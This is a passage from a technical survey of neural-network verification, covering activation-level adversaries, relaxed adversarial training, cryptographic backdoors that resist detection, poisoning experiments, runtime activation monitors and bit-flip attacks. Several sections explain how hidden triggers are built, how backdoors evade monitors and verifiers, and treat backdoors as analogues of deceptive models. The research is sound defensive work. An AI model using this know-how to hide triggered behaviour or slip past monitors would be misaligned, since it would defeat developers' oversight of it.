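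Rare switches have the same problem in a milder form. A neuron that is 1 on a share $p$ of the reference inputs and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. To turn it on, the adversary must change it by 2 standard deviations if $p$ is one half, and by 100 if $p$ is 1 in 10,000. The hidden switch that developers most want to test therefore requires the largest change, measured in standard deviations. Adding a small constant to every variance limits the size of this change, but the constant is in the original units, so rescaling can defeat the budget again.

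A concept may also be spread over many neurons. Suppose later layers read a yes-or-no flag from one neuron, or from 100 neurons that carry nothing else. The smallest edit that turns the flag on depends on how the network stores it:

| How the network stores the flag | Neurons to change | Change in each | Euclidean length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One neuron with value 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 neurons with value 1, which later layers average | 100 | 1 | 10 |
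| 100 neurons with value 0.01, which later layers add up | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

If the Euclidean length of the change is limited to 1, the adversary can flip the flag in the first and third cases but not in the second. After whitening, flipping the flag takes a change of the same size in all three cases, but that size still depends on how often the flag is on in the reference data.

Limiting the number of neurons an adversary can change is no better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds a network from three copies of another and takes a majority vote of their outputs, so changing any one weight never changes the result. The same construction works against edits to activations, because editing one hidden neuron in a copy changes at most one of the three votes. With $2k + 1$ copies, no set of $k$ edits made before the vote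 can change the output. Any network, harmless or not, can therefore be made to pass a test that allows a fixed number of such edits by combining enough copies of it in this way.

Using any of these budgets on another network requires checking what it permits there. The check has to be repeated during training, because each change to the weights can change what the budget permits.

### Whether changes are tied together

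A size limit also has to state how the neurons share it. For the small network, with a limit of 0.3, the choice decides whether the specification holds:

| Rule for $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ | Highest $y$ | Meets "at most 0.4" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each at most 0.3 in size | 0.6 | no |
| Euclidean length at most 0.3 | about 0.42 | no |
| Sizes add up to at most 0.3 | 0.3 | yes |
| Both changes equal | 0 | yes |

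Ties that a verifier derives from the weights are safe, because they hold for every permitted input. Ties observed in data may fail on exactly the inputs that matter. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give an example found by Thomas Read. An honest formula takes $n$ bits and outputs 1 if the last two are both 1. The backdoored version keeps a running value $r$, which starts as $x_1$. It then goes through $x_2$ to $x_{n-1}$ and updates

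$$r \leftarrow \big(r \text{ or } (x_n \text{ and } x_k)\big) \text{ and } x_k$$

If $x_n = 1$, each update sets $r$ to $x_k$, so the final output is $x_{n-1}$, as in the honest formula. If $x_n = 0$, $r$ stays at 1 only while every bit so far has been 1. The two formulas therefore disagree only on the input with $n - 1$ ones followed by a zero.

A monitor that checks each logic gate separately would not flag this input, because on random inputs every gate receives every pattern of values at least one time in eight. Only the combination of $r = 1$ and $x_n = 0$ is rare late in the formula, and no gate reads both values directly. A specification that permitted only common combinations would exclude the trigger.

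An adversary who can set $r$ freely finds the backdoor with one edit. On an ordinary input with $x_{n-1} = 1$ and $x_n = 0$, setting $r$ to 1 before the last update makes the output 1, where the honest formula gives 0. If $r$ starts at 0 instead of $x_1$, the formula agrees with the honest one on every input, but the same edit still makes it fail. Without the tie, the specification therefore covers the trigger but also rejects a harmless formula.

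### What a change may depend on

The adversary in the general form may choose its change after seeing the input. If every combination of input and change must pass, the order of these choices doesn't matter, because a single bad combination violates the specification.

If the specification tolerates some failures, it matters whether the adversary chooses the change before or after seeing the input. Suppose a network outputs $y = cx$, where $x$ is 1 or −1 equally often and $c$ is a hidden value that is normally 0. The adversary may set $c$ to 0.5 or −0.5, and the specification requires $y \le 0.4$ on at least half of all inputs. An adversary who must use the same $c$ for every input can cause failures on only half of them, so the network passes. An adversary who sees $x$ first can make $y$ equal 0.5 every time, so the network fails.

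When the adversary can change several layers, the specification must also state what the changes are measured from. For example, a network might have 30 layers that pass their values on unaltered, with a budget of 0.1 at each. If the budget limits the distance from the activations of an undisturbed run, the last layer differs from that run by at most 0.1. If it limits what the adversary adds at each layer, the changes accumulate and the last layer can differ by 3. The error from relaxing each neuron separately also accumulates from layer to layer.

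### What counts as acceptable output

An output condition that is reasonable for real inputs can be impossible to satisfy when an adversary can change internal activations. Suppose a model must answer every question correctly, and the adversary can turn the activations for "What is 2 + 2?" into those for "What is 3 + 3?". The model will then answer 6, which is wrong for the prompt even though it correctly answers the question its activations represent.

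This conflict is general. Coverage of $x'$ means that some permitted change turns $f(x)$ into $f(x')$, and the rest of the network then produces the same output as it would for $x'$. If $x$ and $x'$ need different answers, a network that answers $x'$ correctly cannot satisfy a condition that requires the right answer to $x$. A condition such as $y \le 0.4$ avoids this conflict because it is the same for every input. For a language model, a similar condition would ban certain outputs, such as working instructions for a weapon, whatever the question.

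*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes Christiano's two conditions for a notion of acceptable behavior. A model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average should be good enough, and requiring acceptable behavior "wouldn't make a hard problem too much harder". Whether a notion that meets both conditions exists for a given task is an empirical question. A ban on weapon instructions is easy to state for an ordinary chatbot, but the specification for a model that helps chemists would have to draw a line between permitted and forbidden help, and the model's correct answers may lie close to that line.

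### Weighting situations by probability

Every choice so far either permits a situation or forbids it. In 2019 Hubinger proposed weighting situations by how likely they are. His adversary still produces a pseudo-input $\alpha$, but the penalty for this description is

$$P(\alpha) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \alpha)$$

where $P(\alpha)$ is the probability that an input in deployment fits the description. The adversary looks for the description with the highest penalty.

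This penalty can never exceed the true probability of failure, because the product is the probability that an input both fits the description and makes the model fail:

$$P(\alpha) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \alpha) = P(\alpha \text{ and failure}) \le P(\text{failure})$$

Suppose the model will meet a million inputs. Twenty contain the factors of RSA-2048, and the model fails on ten of those and on five of the other inputs, so its true failure rate is 15 in a million. The description "contains the factors" has a penalty of 10 in a million, which is the probability that an input fits the description (20 in a million) times the failure rate on inputs that do (one half). The description "any input" has a penalty equal to the true failure rate, because every input fits it.

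The two sides are equal whenever some available description covers all the failures, apart from failures with probability zero. Hubinger's footnote stated the stricter condition that a description must fit the failures and nothing else. A reader corrected him with the example of a description that fits every input.

Weighting descriptions by probability removes the need to forbid unfair ones. The description "an input that would make this model kill everyone" guarantees failure, but its penalty is only the probability that such an input occurs, which is 0 if none exists. The same weighting works for internal changes if the weight of a region of activations is the probability that a deployment input produces activations in it. The state $a = 1$, $b = 0$ in the small network then has a weight of 0 and causes no false alarm.

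The difficulty moves to estimating the probabilities. With "any input" as the description, the adversary contributes nothing and the estimator does all the work. A more specific description helps if it makes the conditional probability easier to judge. Hubinger splits the task of oversight into four requirements:

- If the estimator puts the probability of failure below some $\varepsilon$, the true probability is below $\varepsilon$.
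- If a model's true probability of failure is above $\varepsilon$, some description convinces the estimator of this.
- The adversary can find such a description without too much difficulty.
- Developers can obtain a model that the estimator confidently judges to be safe.

The need for a convincing description corresponds to coverage, and the need for an obtainable model to satisfiability. Hubinger considers the second need the most critical, because the model must be both safe and transparent enough for the estimator to be sure of it.

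Observing good behavior is a slow way to establish small probabilities. Hubinger's post considers a model that behaved acceptably on $n$ training inputs and will meet $m$ more from the same distribution. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of at least one failure is

$$\frac{m}{m + n + 1}$$

To bring this down to 1%, developers need about 99 training inputs for every deployment input, and the result holds only if both sets of inputs come from the same distribution.

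A weighted penalty also provides no worst-case guarantee. It gives almost no weight to a catastrophe that occurs on one input in a billion, and it depends on a forecast of which inputs the model will receive. That forecast can become wrong. For example, if someone published the factors of RSA-2048, the model would become much more likely to see them. Attackers who choose the model's inputs can also raise the probability of a failure.

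### Behavior that someone has hidden on purpose

Cryptographers have proved that some hidden behavior is impossible to find efficiently. Their theorems rely on different assumptions, and only some of the theorems limit an adversary who can edit activations.

Goldwasser and colleagues study a trainer who delivers a classifier with a backdoor and keeps a secret key that activates it. Their construction for arbitrary models uses digital signatures. The backdoored network treats one part of its input as a message and another as a signature. If the signature is valid, the network produces the output the message specifies. Otherwise, it behaves like the original network. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find any input on which the two networks differ, even with access to all the weights. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

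This result states the RSA-2048 example as a theorem. It rules out any efficient search over inputs but doesn't limit an internal adversary. The construction doesn't hide the signature check, so an adversary can set the neuron for "signature valid" to 1 without forging anything, as long as the specification permits that edit. An attacker who knew the budget could respond by storing many copies of the check's result.

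The stronger construction hides the backdoor from someone who inspects every weight. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of random features:

$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from a normal distribution and then trains only the output weights. The malicious trainer draws each $g_i$ from a distribution that looks normal, except that its product with a secret vector $s$ is always extremely close to a half-integer such as 1/2 or 3/2. Adding $s$ to the input therefore shifts every cosine by half a period, plus some whole periods:

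$$\phi_i(x + s) \approx -\phi_i(x)$$

All the features change sign, so the classification does too. The vector $s$ is small compared with a typical input, and the same $s$ works for every input. The proof assumes that at least one of two standard lattice problems is hard even for quantum computers, and that the trained classifier keeps a small margin on every input. Under these assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of network apart, even given the training data.

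An efficient internal adversary is such an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it. Harmful edits are easy to find in these networks, but no easier than in the honest ones. To cover the backdoor, the specification must let the adversary turn $\phi(x)$ into $-\phi(x)$. Moving more than halfway from $\phi(x)$ to $-\phi(x)$ reverses the sign of the output, whatever the output weights are. A ball around $\phi(x)$ large enough to cover the backdoor therefore lets the adversary defeat every honest network of this form, so coverage and satisfiability can't both hold at this layer.

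The example also shows why a change may need to depend on the input. The key $s$ is the same for every input, but it changes the hidden layer by $-2\phi(x)$, which depends on $x$. A specification that allows only one fixed change to the features would not cover the backdoor.

The theorem also limits verifiers. Suppose a fast, sound verifier could prove, for many honest networks of this kind, that no input change as small as $s$ alters the label. It could never prove this for a backdoored network, so its results would distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. Goldwasser and colleagues call such backdoors a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. Conversely, if a training method reliably produces networks with a proof of robustness that a fast program can check, nobody can plant an undetectable backdoor within the proven radius, because the backdoored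 network would lack the proof.

A user can also neutralize a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues use a form of randomized smoothing for this. If the network's output lies between −1 and 1 and the noise has size $\sigma$, the averaged outputs for two inputs a distance $r$ apart differ by at most

$$\frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\, r$$

This holds for any network, including one from a malicious trainer. A larger $\sigma$ covers larger triggers but makes the averaged network less accurate, and an attacker who knows $\sigma$ can design a trigger that exceeds it.

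### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

Christiano and colleagues give the defender an easier task, which is to decide whether one particular input activates a backdoor. Their game goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
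4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must tell which.

The defender sees the complete description of the function. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it in advance could make the two cases look alike.

With unlimited computing time, success depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender's best chance of winning is

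$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC} \cdot \varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The winning strategy doesn't look inside the function. The defender learns new functions from small samples of the suspect's answers, so small that most of them miss the altered inputs. The new functions then vote on the input in question, and the defender raises the alarm if the majority disagrees with the suspect. If a fast learning algorithm exists for the class, a fast defense exists too.

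Looking inside the model can be much faster. For decision trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf the input reaches. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must be at an unusually deep leaf in either the original or the altered tree, and random inputs rarely reach leaves that deep in the original tree.

For general circuits, no efficient defense exists if one-way functions exist and indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such obfuscation rewrites a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits it came from. The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function. To make the backdoored version, the attacker removes the information needed to compute the value at $x^*$, stores the opposite value for that input, and obfuscates the result. Even given the whole circuit and the trigger,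 an efficient defender does no noticeably better than a coin toss.

This theorem also limits internal adversaries. Any fast procedure that edits gates, observes the results and decides whether the circuit has a backdoor is a defender in this game, so it fails. Harmful edits are still easy to find, since flipping the last gate changes the output of both circuits, but finding them doesn't help detect a backdoor.

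The relevance of this construction to trained networks is less certain. Christiano and colleagues, who study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive models, think ordinary training is unlikely to produce it, though training may well produce networks that are obfuscated in a looser sense. They also point out that developers can examine the whole training process. In the construction, anyone with the original key could easily detect the trigger. But the analogy is also flawed because a deceptive model need not use a randomly chosen trigger, which could make detection harder.

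How the backdoor gets into the model also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. The model must learn the trigger condition from those labels. A defender with as many labeled examples from the same distribution can run the same training and learn the condition too. An attacker therefore cannot use labels to install a condition that is too hard to learn. This result does not apply to the constructions with signatures, tampered random numbers and obfuscated circuits, because the attacker writes the secret into the model by another route.

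Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger condition depended on the number at one secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the condition with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, the condition combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both the attacker's models and the defender's reconstructions stayed at about 50%, the accuracy of guessing. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for cryptographic security, so this failure shows a limit of gradient training more than of computation in general.

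In the theorem, the defender has labeled examples of the trigger, which developers lack in the RSA-2048 case. Kaneko also tried to obtain such examples by searching for triggers in the backdoored model. When the condition was the presence of one or two secret strings, the defender needed no more examples than with true labels. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

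## Proofs that cover changes to neurons and weights

Several teams have proved properties specified in terms of a network's hidden activations, a representation learned from those activations, or the network's stored weights. They worked with image classifiers, driving networks and small controllers, not language models. Most used data to define the set of permitted activations. A new input can produce activations outside that set, where the proof doesn't apply, so users need a way to detect this.

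### Ranges from data, checked on every image

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied a network from the carmaker Audi. The network takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there. It is a backup for another system. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left".

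Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as limits on pixels, and networks of this kind can have millions of neurons. Cheng and colleagues avoided both problems by starting the proof at a layer close to the output. Let $f$ be the network up to that layer and $g$ the few layers after it. They trained a small extra classifier $h$, which reads the activations $f(x)$ and reports whether the road bends to the right. The property to prove is then that no activations $v$ in some set $S$ satisfy both

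$$h(v) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad g(v) = \text{far left}$$

If $S$ contains the activations of every possible image, the proof has coverage. A verifier can derive such a set from the limits on the pixels, but it also covers pictures that no camera would record, such as images without any texture. The counterexamples it led to were so unrealistic that experts rejected them. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a smaller set $\tilde S$ from data and added a check:

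1. Run the network on the training images and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in the chosen layer. If one neuron's values run from −0.1 to 0.6, $\tilde S$ lets it take any value in that range.
2. Prove the property for every point in $\tilde S$, including combinations of values that no image produces.
3. While the car is driving, check whether the activations for each new image lie in $\tilde S$.
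4. If they do, the proof applies to this image, even if the training data contained nothing like it. If they don't, raise a warning.

So as long as $h$ classifies the road correctly, every image leads to either an output with the property or a warning. The set $\tilde S$ may leave out real activations, but the monitor detects them when they occur. A smaller $\tilde S$ makes the proof easier and the warnings more frequent. Cheng and colleagues don't report how frequent the warnings would be, and the car still needs a safe way to respond to one.

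Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the choice of $\tilde S$. In the small network, with $a = b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $y = a - b$, suppose $x$ runs from 0.2 to 0.9 in the data. Each neuron's recorded range is then 0.2 to 0.9, which permits $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.2$ and $y = 0.7$, so the proof of $y \le 0.4$ fails. Separate ranges were often too loose for Audi's network as well, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the lowest and highest difference between neighboring neurons. In the small network, this difference is always 0 in the data. Adding this constraint to $\tilde S$ forces $a = b$, and the proof succeeds.

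This tie comes from data and may fail on new inputs. In the version of the network with a second input $t$, where $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - t)$ and $t$ was 0 throughout the data, the whitened budget left out violations of the tie, but the monitor detects them. At $x = 0.9$ and $t = 0.7$, the monitor raises a warning because the activations differ by 0.7 instead of 0, even though both are within their ranges.

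The method also avoids falsely certifying the backdoored formula that Thomas Read found. A monitor that checks each gate separately raises no warning on the trigger, so the trigger's values lie inside $\tilde S$. The proof fails because it has to cover those values.

For Audi's network, the data came from a stretch of the German A9 highway, in different weather and lanes. The layers after the chosen one were simple enough for an exact solver based on mixed-integer programming. Cheng and colleagues proved that, under the assumptions above, the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight in that case, and they suspect the cause is the network itself.

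Some properties never reached the proof stage. When the team trained $h$ to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. The late layers had apparently discarded this information because choosing the next point didn't require it. Late layers are easier to verify, but they support fewer specifications.

The main remaining assumption is that $h$ is accurate. The proof doesn't cover an image of a right bend that $h$ fails to recognize, and the monitor may not flag it either. If such images make up a share $\gamma$ of all images, the property can fail without a warning on at most that share. This bound is an average over ordinary driving, but someone who can alter the camera image might be able to fool $h$ deliberately.

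### Patterns of on and off neurons

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) also uses activations to describe a class of images, but its specification permits only activations that an image can produce. The paper is motivated by how small a region ordinary robustness proofs cover around each image. The largest pixel change allowed in the MNIST benchmarks of the 2021 verification competition was 0.05. Any two images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel, so proofs around the training images cover none of the test images.

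Their alternative is a neural activation pattern, which lists neurons that must be on and neurons that must be off. All other neurons can be either on or off. Any image that fits the pattern is a permitted input, however far it is from any training image.

Geng and colleagues find a pattern for the digit 1 by measuring the share of training images of a 1 for which each neuron is on. A neuron goes on the first list if its share is at least $\delta$, and on the second if it is at most $1 - \delta$. Lowering $\delta$ puts more neurons on the lists, so fewer images fit the pattern.

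| $\delta$ | Test images of a 1 that fit (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

The networks had four or six layers of 256 neurons. For $\delta = 0.99$, the verifier Marabou proved that every image that fits the pattern gets the label 1. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of a 1. It also makes the proof easier because it fixes each listed neuron as on or off, so Marabou doesn't have to consider both cases.

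Whether an image can fit the patterns of two digits at once depends on $\delta$. At $\delta = 1$, the team could construct such an image for any pair of digits, so the patterns can't determine the label. At $\delta = 0.99$, they proved that no such image exists for any pair.

A pattern can also be combined with a limit on pixel changes. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST competition problems with known adversarial examples. When they allowed only images that also fit the pattern for $\delta = 0.99$, they proved all seven at the original pixel limit of 0.05 and six at 0.3. The method worked less well on CIFAR-10. For a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs, they proved three of seven problems at a limit of 0.12, and each proof ruled out only one wrong label.

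The adversarial examples in these problems still exist, but the proofs succeed because the examples don't fit the pattern and the specification leaves them out. In practice, the proof is therefore useful only with a check that each new input fits the pattern, much like the monitor in the car.

A pattern also gives no protection against someone who edits activations. In the small network, the pattern "both neurons on" permits inputs from 0 to 1, all of which give $y = 0$. It doesn't permit $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.2$, because no input produces that pair. Cheng and colleagues prove their property even for points in $\tilde S$ that no input produces, so their proof covers some edits to the chosen layer.

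Finally, the proof concerns the label the network assigns, which may be wrong. At $\delta = 0.99$, up to four test images of other digits fit the pattern for a given digit. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) continues this work by looking for minimal patterns. Removing a neuron from a pattern can only enlarge the set of images that fit, so a proof for the smaller pattern covers at least the same images.

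### Specifications in words

Lists of neurons are hard for people to interpret. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) write specifications with words such as "wheels" and "ears" in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. One example requires the concept "wheels" to be more strongly present than "ears" in a classifier's internal representation of any image it labels as a truck.

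To give the words a meaning, they use CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on images with captions. CLIP converts images and text into vectors of 512 numbers, and the vectors for a matching image and caption should point in similar directions. The direction for "metallic", for example, is the average of the vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object".

The network under test was a ResNet18 that sorts images into ten classes with 96.73% accuracy. Its last hidden layer also has 512 activations, which form the embedding $w$. Mangal and colleagues fitted a linear map with an offset, $z = Mw + d$, to predict CLIP's embedding of an image from the ResNet's. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the directions for "wheels" and "ears", scaled to length 1. The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between $z$ and its direction, so "wheels" is stronger if

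$$\frac{z \cdot q_1}{\|z\|} > \frac{z \cdot q_2}{\|z\|}$$

The length of $z$ cancels, which leaves a condition that is linear in the embedding:

$$(Mw + d) \cdot (q_1 - q_2) > 0$$

The ResNet computes its class scores from $w$ with a single linear layer, so "the label is truck" is also a set of linear conditions on $w$. A linear program can therefore find the worst violation within a box of embeddings. Solving it took at most a few seconds for each specification, because the solver does not analyze the layers that process the image.

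Without a limit on the embeddings, proofs usually failed on points that correspond to no meaningful image. Mangal and colleagues tried three kinds of box for each class:

- The box spans the lowest and highest value of each activation over all images that the network assigns to the class.
- The box uses only the images among these that the network classifies correctly.
- Several smaller boxes each cover a group of images that activate similar neurons.

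Smaller boxes had smaller violations. On trucks, the network came close to satisfying "rectangular is stronger than patterned" but violated "wheels is stronger than colored eyes" by much more. Two of the eleven small boxes for trucks had no violations, but each contained only a single point. The team concludes that proofs are possible even for large models but hold only in small regions.

Large violations don't necessarily indicate a problem with the network, because the adversary can choose each activation in a 512-dimensional box separately, and most combinations may match no image. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to such combinations. The boxes may also leave out the embeddings of new images. Mangal and colleagues suggest checking specifications at run time, but they had no monitor to detect embeddings outside the boxes.

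The proofs also assume that the translated concepts match the meanings of their words. The linear map explained 79% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings on test images, so the translation is approximate. In one case, the ResNet labeled a plane as a ship. CLIP recognized the plane when it processed the image, but the translated embedding gave "ship". Mangal and colleagues therefore tested statistically whether the translated concepts behave as people would expect, and tried to prove only relations that held on more than 95% of the training images.

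They interpret a proof as evidence that the network chooses a label for the right reasons, but the proof shows only that two linear functions of the embedding are related within a box. "Wheels" could be stronger than "ears" for every truck in the box even if the network recognizes trucks by the road beneath them.

### Codes from an image generator

A generative model can represent changes that are hard to express in pixels or words, such as a head turning. An encoder converts an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and a decoder turns a code back into an image. The specification permits a set of codes, such as all those on a path between two views of the same face.

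The older design puts the decoder in front of the network under test, as the two competition benchmarks with generators do. The adversary changes the code that the decoder turns into an input, not the activations of the network under test. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) used this design to verify that a baldness classifier gives the same output for different orientations of a head. It handled networks with nearly 100,000 neurons, partly by bounding the probability of each output. Convex relaxations couldn't prove anything meaningful about these changes in orientation.

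*Generate and Verify* (2020) trained a decoder that turns a configuration into an image, so that a verifier can compare a perception network's estimate with the true configuration. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses regions of latent codes to verify controllers that steer from camera images. In all this work, the quality of the decoder limits what a proof can establish. For example, if the decoder never generates glasses, a proof can make a classifier look insensitive to glasses even though it covers no images that contain them.

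In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) removed the decoder from the proof. They split the classifier at a hidden layer and attached an invertible encoder there, which converts the classifier's hidden activations into a code. Given a set of codes, the verifier runs the encoder backward to get a set of hidden activations, then checks that the rest of the classifier gives the same answer for all of them. The adversary therefore changes the verified network's own activations, but the code determines which changes it can make.

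This made the proofs much faster. The table shows results for a classifier with 72,000 ReLUs that predicts gender from photographs. The specification requires the classifier to give the same answer along a path between two codes that differ in which way the head faces. Each row covers 100 such problems.

| Design | Activations the verifier handles | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided | Average time per proof |
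| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small decoder in front | 86,000 | 59 | 41 | 0 | 32.8 s |
| Larger decoder in front | about 100,000 | 66 | 22 | 12 | 35.3 s |
| ResNet18 decoder in front | 475,000 | 0 | 21 | 79 | none |
| Invertible encoder, 64 numbers | 64 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Invertible encoder, 392 numbers | 648 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 1.9 s |

The two designs prove different things, so the higher share of proofs doesn't mean that the new verifier is more accurate. With a decoder in front, a proof covers every image that the decoder generates from the permitted codes. With the invertible encoder, a proof covers a set of hidden activations, and a separate check is needed to find out whether photographs of turning heads produce activations in that set. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured how far the codes of such images lie from the path. The distances were mostly small, but this statistical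 result doesn't guarantee that the set includes the activations of every such image.

The proofs also depend on tightly restricting how activations can vary relative to one another. Nearly all problems were provable when the permitted set was a path, but fewer than 10% were provable when every number in a code of length 32 could vary independently, and only for changes of up to 0.01.

The verifier's counterexamples can be spurious here too, so Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded each bad code into an image and ran the classifier on it. On the photographs of faces, only 34% of these images were real counterexamples. In all the remaining cases, a gradient search starting from the bad code found a real one nearby, typically within three steps.

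Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, also train the classifier for such proofs. In their system, AuditAI, the classifier and the generator share an encoder, so the code is a hidden layer of the classifier. They use certified training with bounds that start at that layer instead of at the pixels. Each test lets the part of the code that represents one feature, such as the angle of a face, change by up to $\varepsilon$.

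| Task and permitted change | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 1.5$ | $\varepsilon = 2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting glasses, head turns | 1% | 20% | 37% | 48% |
| Detecting glasses, expression changes | 1% | 13% | 29% | 58% |
| Detecting vegetation on towers, clouds change | 2% | 14% | 32% | 44% |
| Detecting pneumonia in X-rays, code changes | 2% | 12% | 24% | 43% |

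The percentages are verified errors, so lower is better. To judge which values of $\varepsilon$ are useful, the team asked people to tell generated X-rays from real ones. People did little better than guessing up to $\varepsilon = 1$, but they were right more than 70% of the time at $\varepsilon = 4$, so proofs for such large changes would partly cover unrealistic images.

AuditAI also checks new inputs, but its check is weaker than the car's monitor. Bharadhwaj and colleagues combine the certified ranges around the training images into one range, using the mean and standard deviation of their endpoints. Suppose two training images have the codes −2 and 2, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The proofs cover codes from −2.5 to −1.5 and from 1.5 to 2.5. The mean code is 0 and the standard deviation is 2, so the combined range runs from −2.5 to 2.5. A new image with code 0 passes the check although no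 proof covers it. The check also ignores the rest of the code, which may differ from the codes of all the training images.

In a separate test, Bharadhwaj and colleagues changed the brightness of images directly in the pixels. Of 1,000 images that AuditAI had certified at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, they counted 96 as open to attack. They used a bounding method, so the count may include images on which no attack would succeed. They see the low number as a sign of robustness, but it also means the certificate doesn't guarantee robustness to real changes in brightness.

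### Changed weights

Weights can also change after training, for example when an engineer rounds them to save memory or when hardware fails. The specification then permits a set of weights as well as a set of inputs. Changing a weight by $\delta$ adds $\delta v$ to the next neuron's sum, where $v$ is the activation that the weight multiplies. The weight change therefore acts like an internal change whose size depends on the input, although $\delta$ is the same for every input.

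The small network has four weights, one from the input to each hidden neuron and one from each hidden neuron to the output. Suppose each may change by up to $\eta$, with $\eta$ below 1. The two hidden neurons no longer have to be equal. The worst case is at $x = 1$, where the adversary increases both weights on the path through $a$ and brings both weights on the path through $b$ closer to 0:

$$y = (1+\eta)^2 - (1-\eta)^2 = 4\eta$$

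The network therefore meets the specification $y \le 0.4$ exactly when $\eta$ is at most 0.1. If only the output weights can change, the largest possible $y$ is $2\eta$, so $\eta$ can be at most 0.2.

Larger networks are harder to verify because both the weights and the activations vary, so the verifier has to bound their products. Interval arithmetic can do this by multiplying each endpoint of one range by each endpoint of the other and taking the lowest and highest results. As with activations, this lets the adversary give the same weight or input a different value for each neuron it affects.

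A fixed limit on weight changes has the same weakness as a fixed limit on activation changes, because rescaling the layers alters how much damage a change of a given size can do. A certificate of this kind is hard to interpret without an external reason for choosing $\eta$.

### Flipped bits

A bit-flip attack changes the stored bits of a network's weights, so the way memory stores a weight determines which changes are possible. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Rowhammer, a technique in which an attacker repeatedly reads neighboring rows of a memory chip until electrical charge leaks and a stored bit changes. The attacker doesn't need access to the memory that holds the network.

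BFAVerifier checks quantized networks, which store each weight as a small whole number. When the computer runs the network, it multiplies each stored number by a step size, which is determined by the largest weight or bias in the layer. The bits of a four-bit number are worth −8, 4, 2 and 1, and the stored number is the sum of the values of the bits that are 1.

In the small network, the output weight of $b$ is −1. With a step of 1/7, the memory stores it as −7, or 1001 in bits. An attacker who can flip one of these bits has four options:

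| Bit flipped | Stored bits | New weight | Highest $y$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1001 | −1 | 0 |
| Worth 1 | 1000 | −8/7 | 0 |
| Worth 2 | 1011 | −5/7 | 0.29 |
| Worth 4 | 1101 | −3/7 | 0.57 |
| Worth −8 | 0001 | 1/7 | 1.14 |

Two of the four flips violate $y \le 0.4$, and rescaling the network doesn't change that. If the hidden weights grow tenfold and the output weights shrink to a tenth, each layer's step changes by the same factor as its weights. The stored numbers therefore stay the same, and flipping a weight's bit has the same effect on $y$ as before.

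The simplest way to verify a network against one flip is to make every possible flip in turn and verify each altered network. An ACAS Xu network with about 13,000 parameters of eight bits each would require about 104,000 separate proofs. BFAVerifier reduces this work as follows:

1. Replace the attacked parameter with an interval that contains all the values the attacker can give it.
2. Compute bounds on the output for all permitted inputs and all values in the interval. The method extends DeepPoly to parameters that aren't fixed.
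3. If the bounds are too loose, divide the interval into smaller ones and try again.
4. If this also fails, translate the problem exactly into a mixed-integer program and let a solver decide it.

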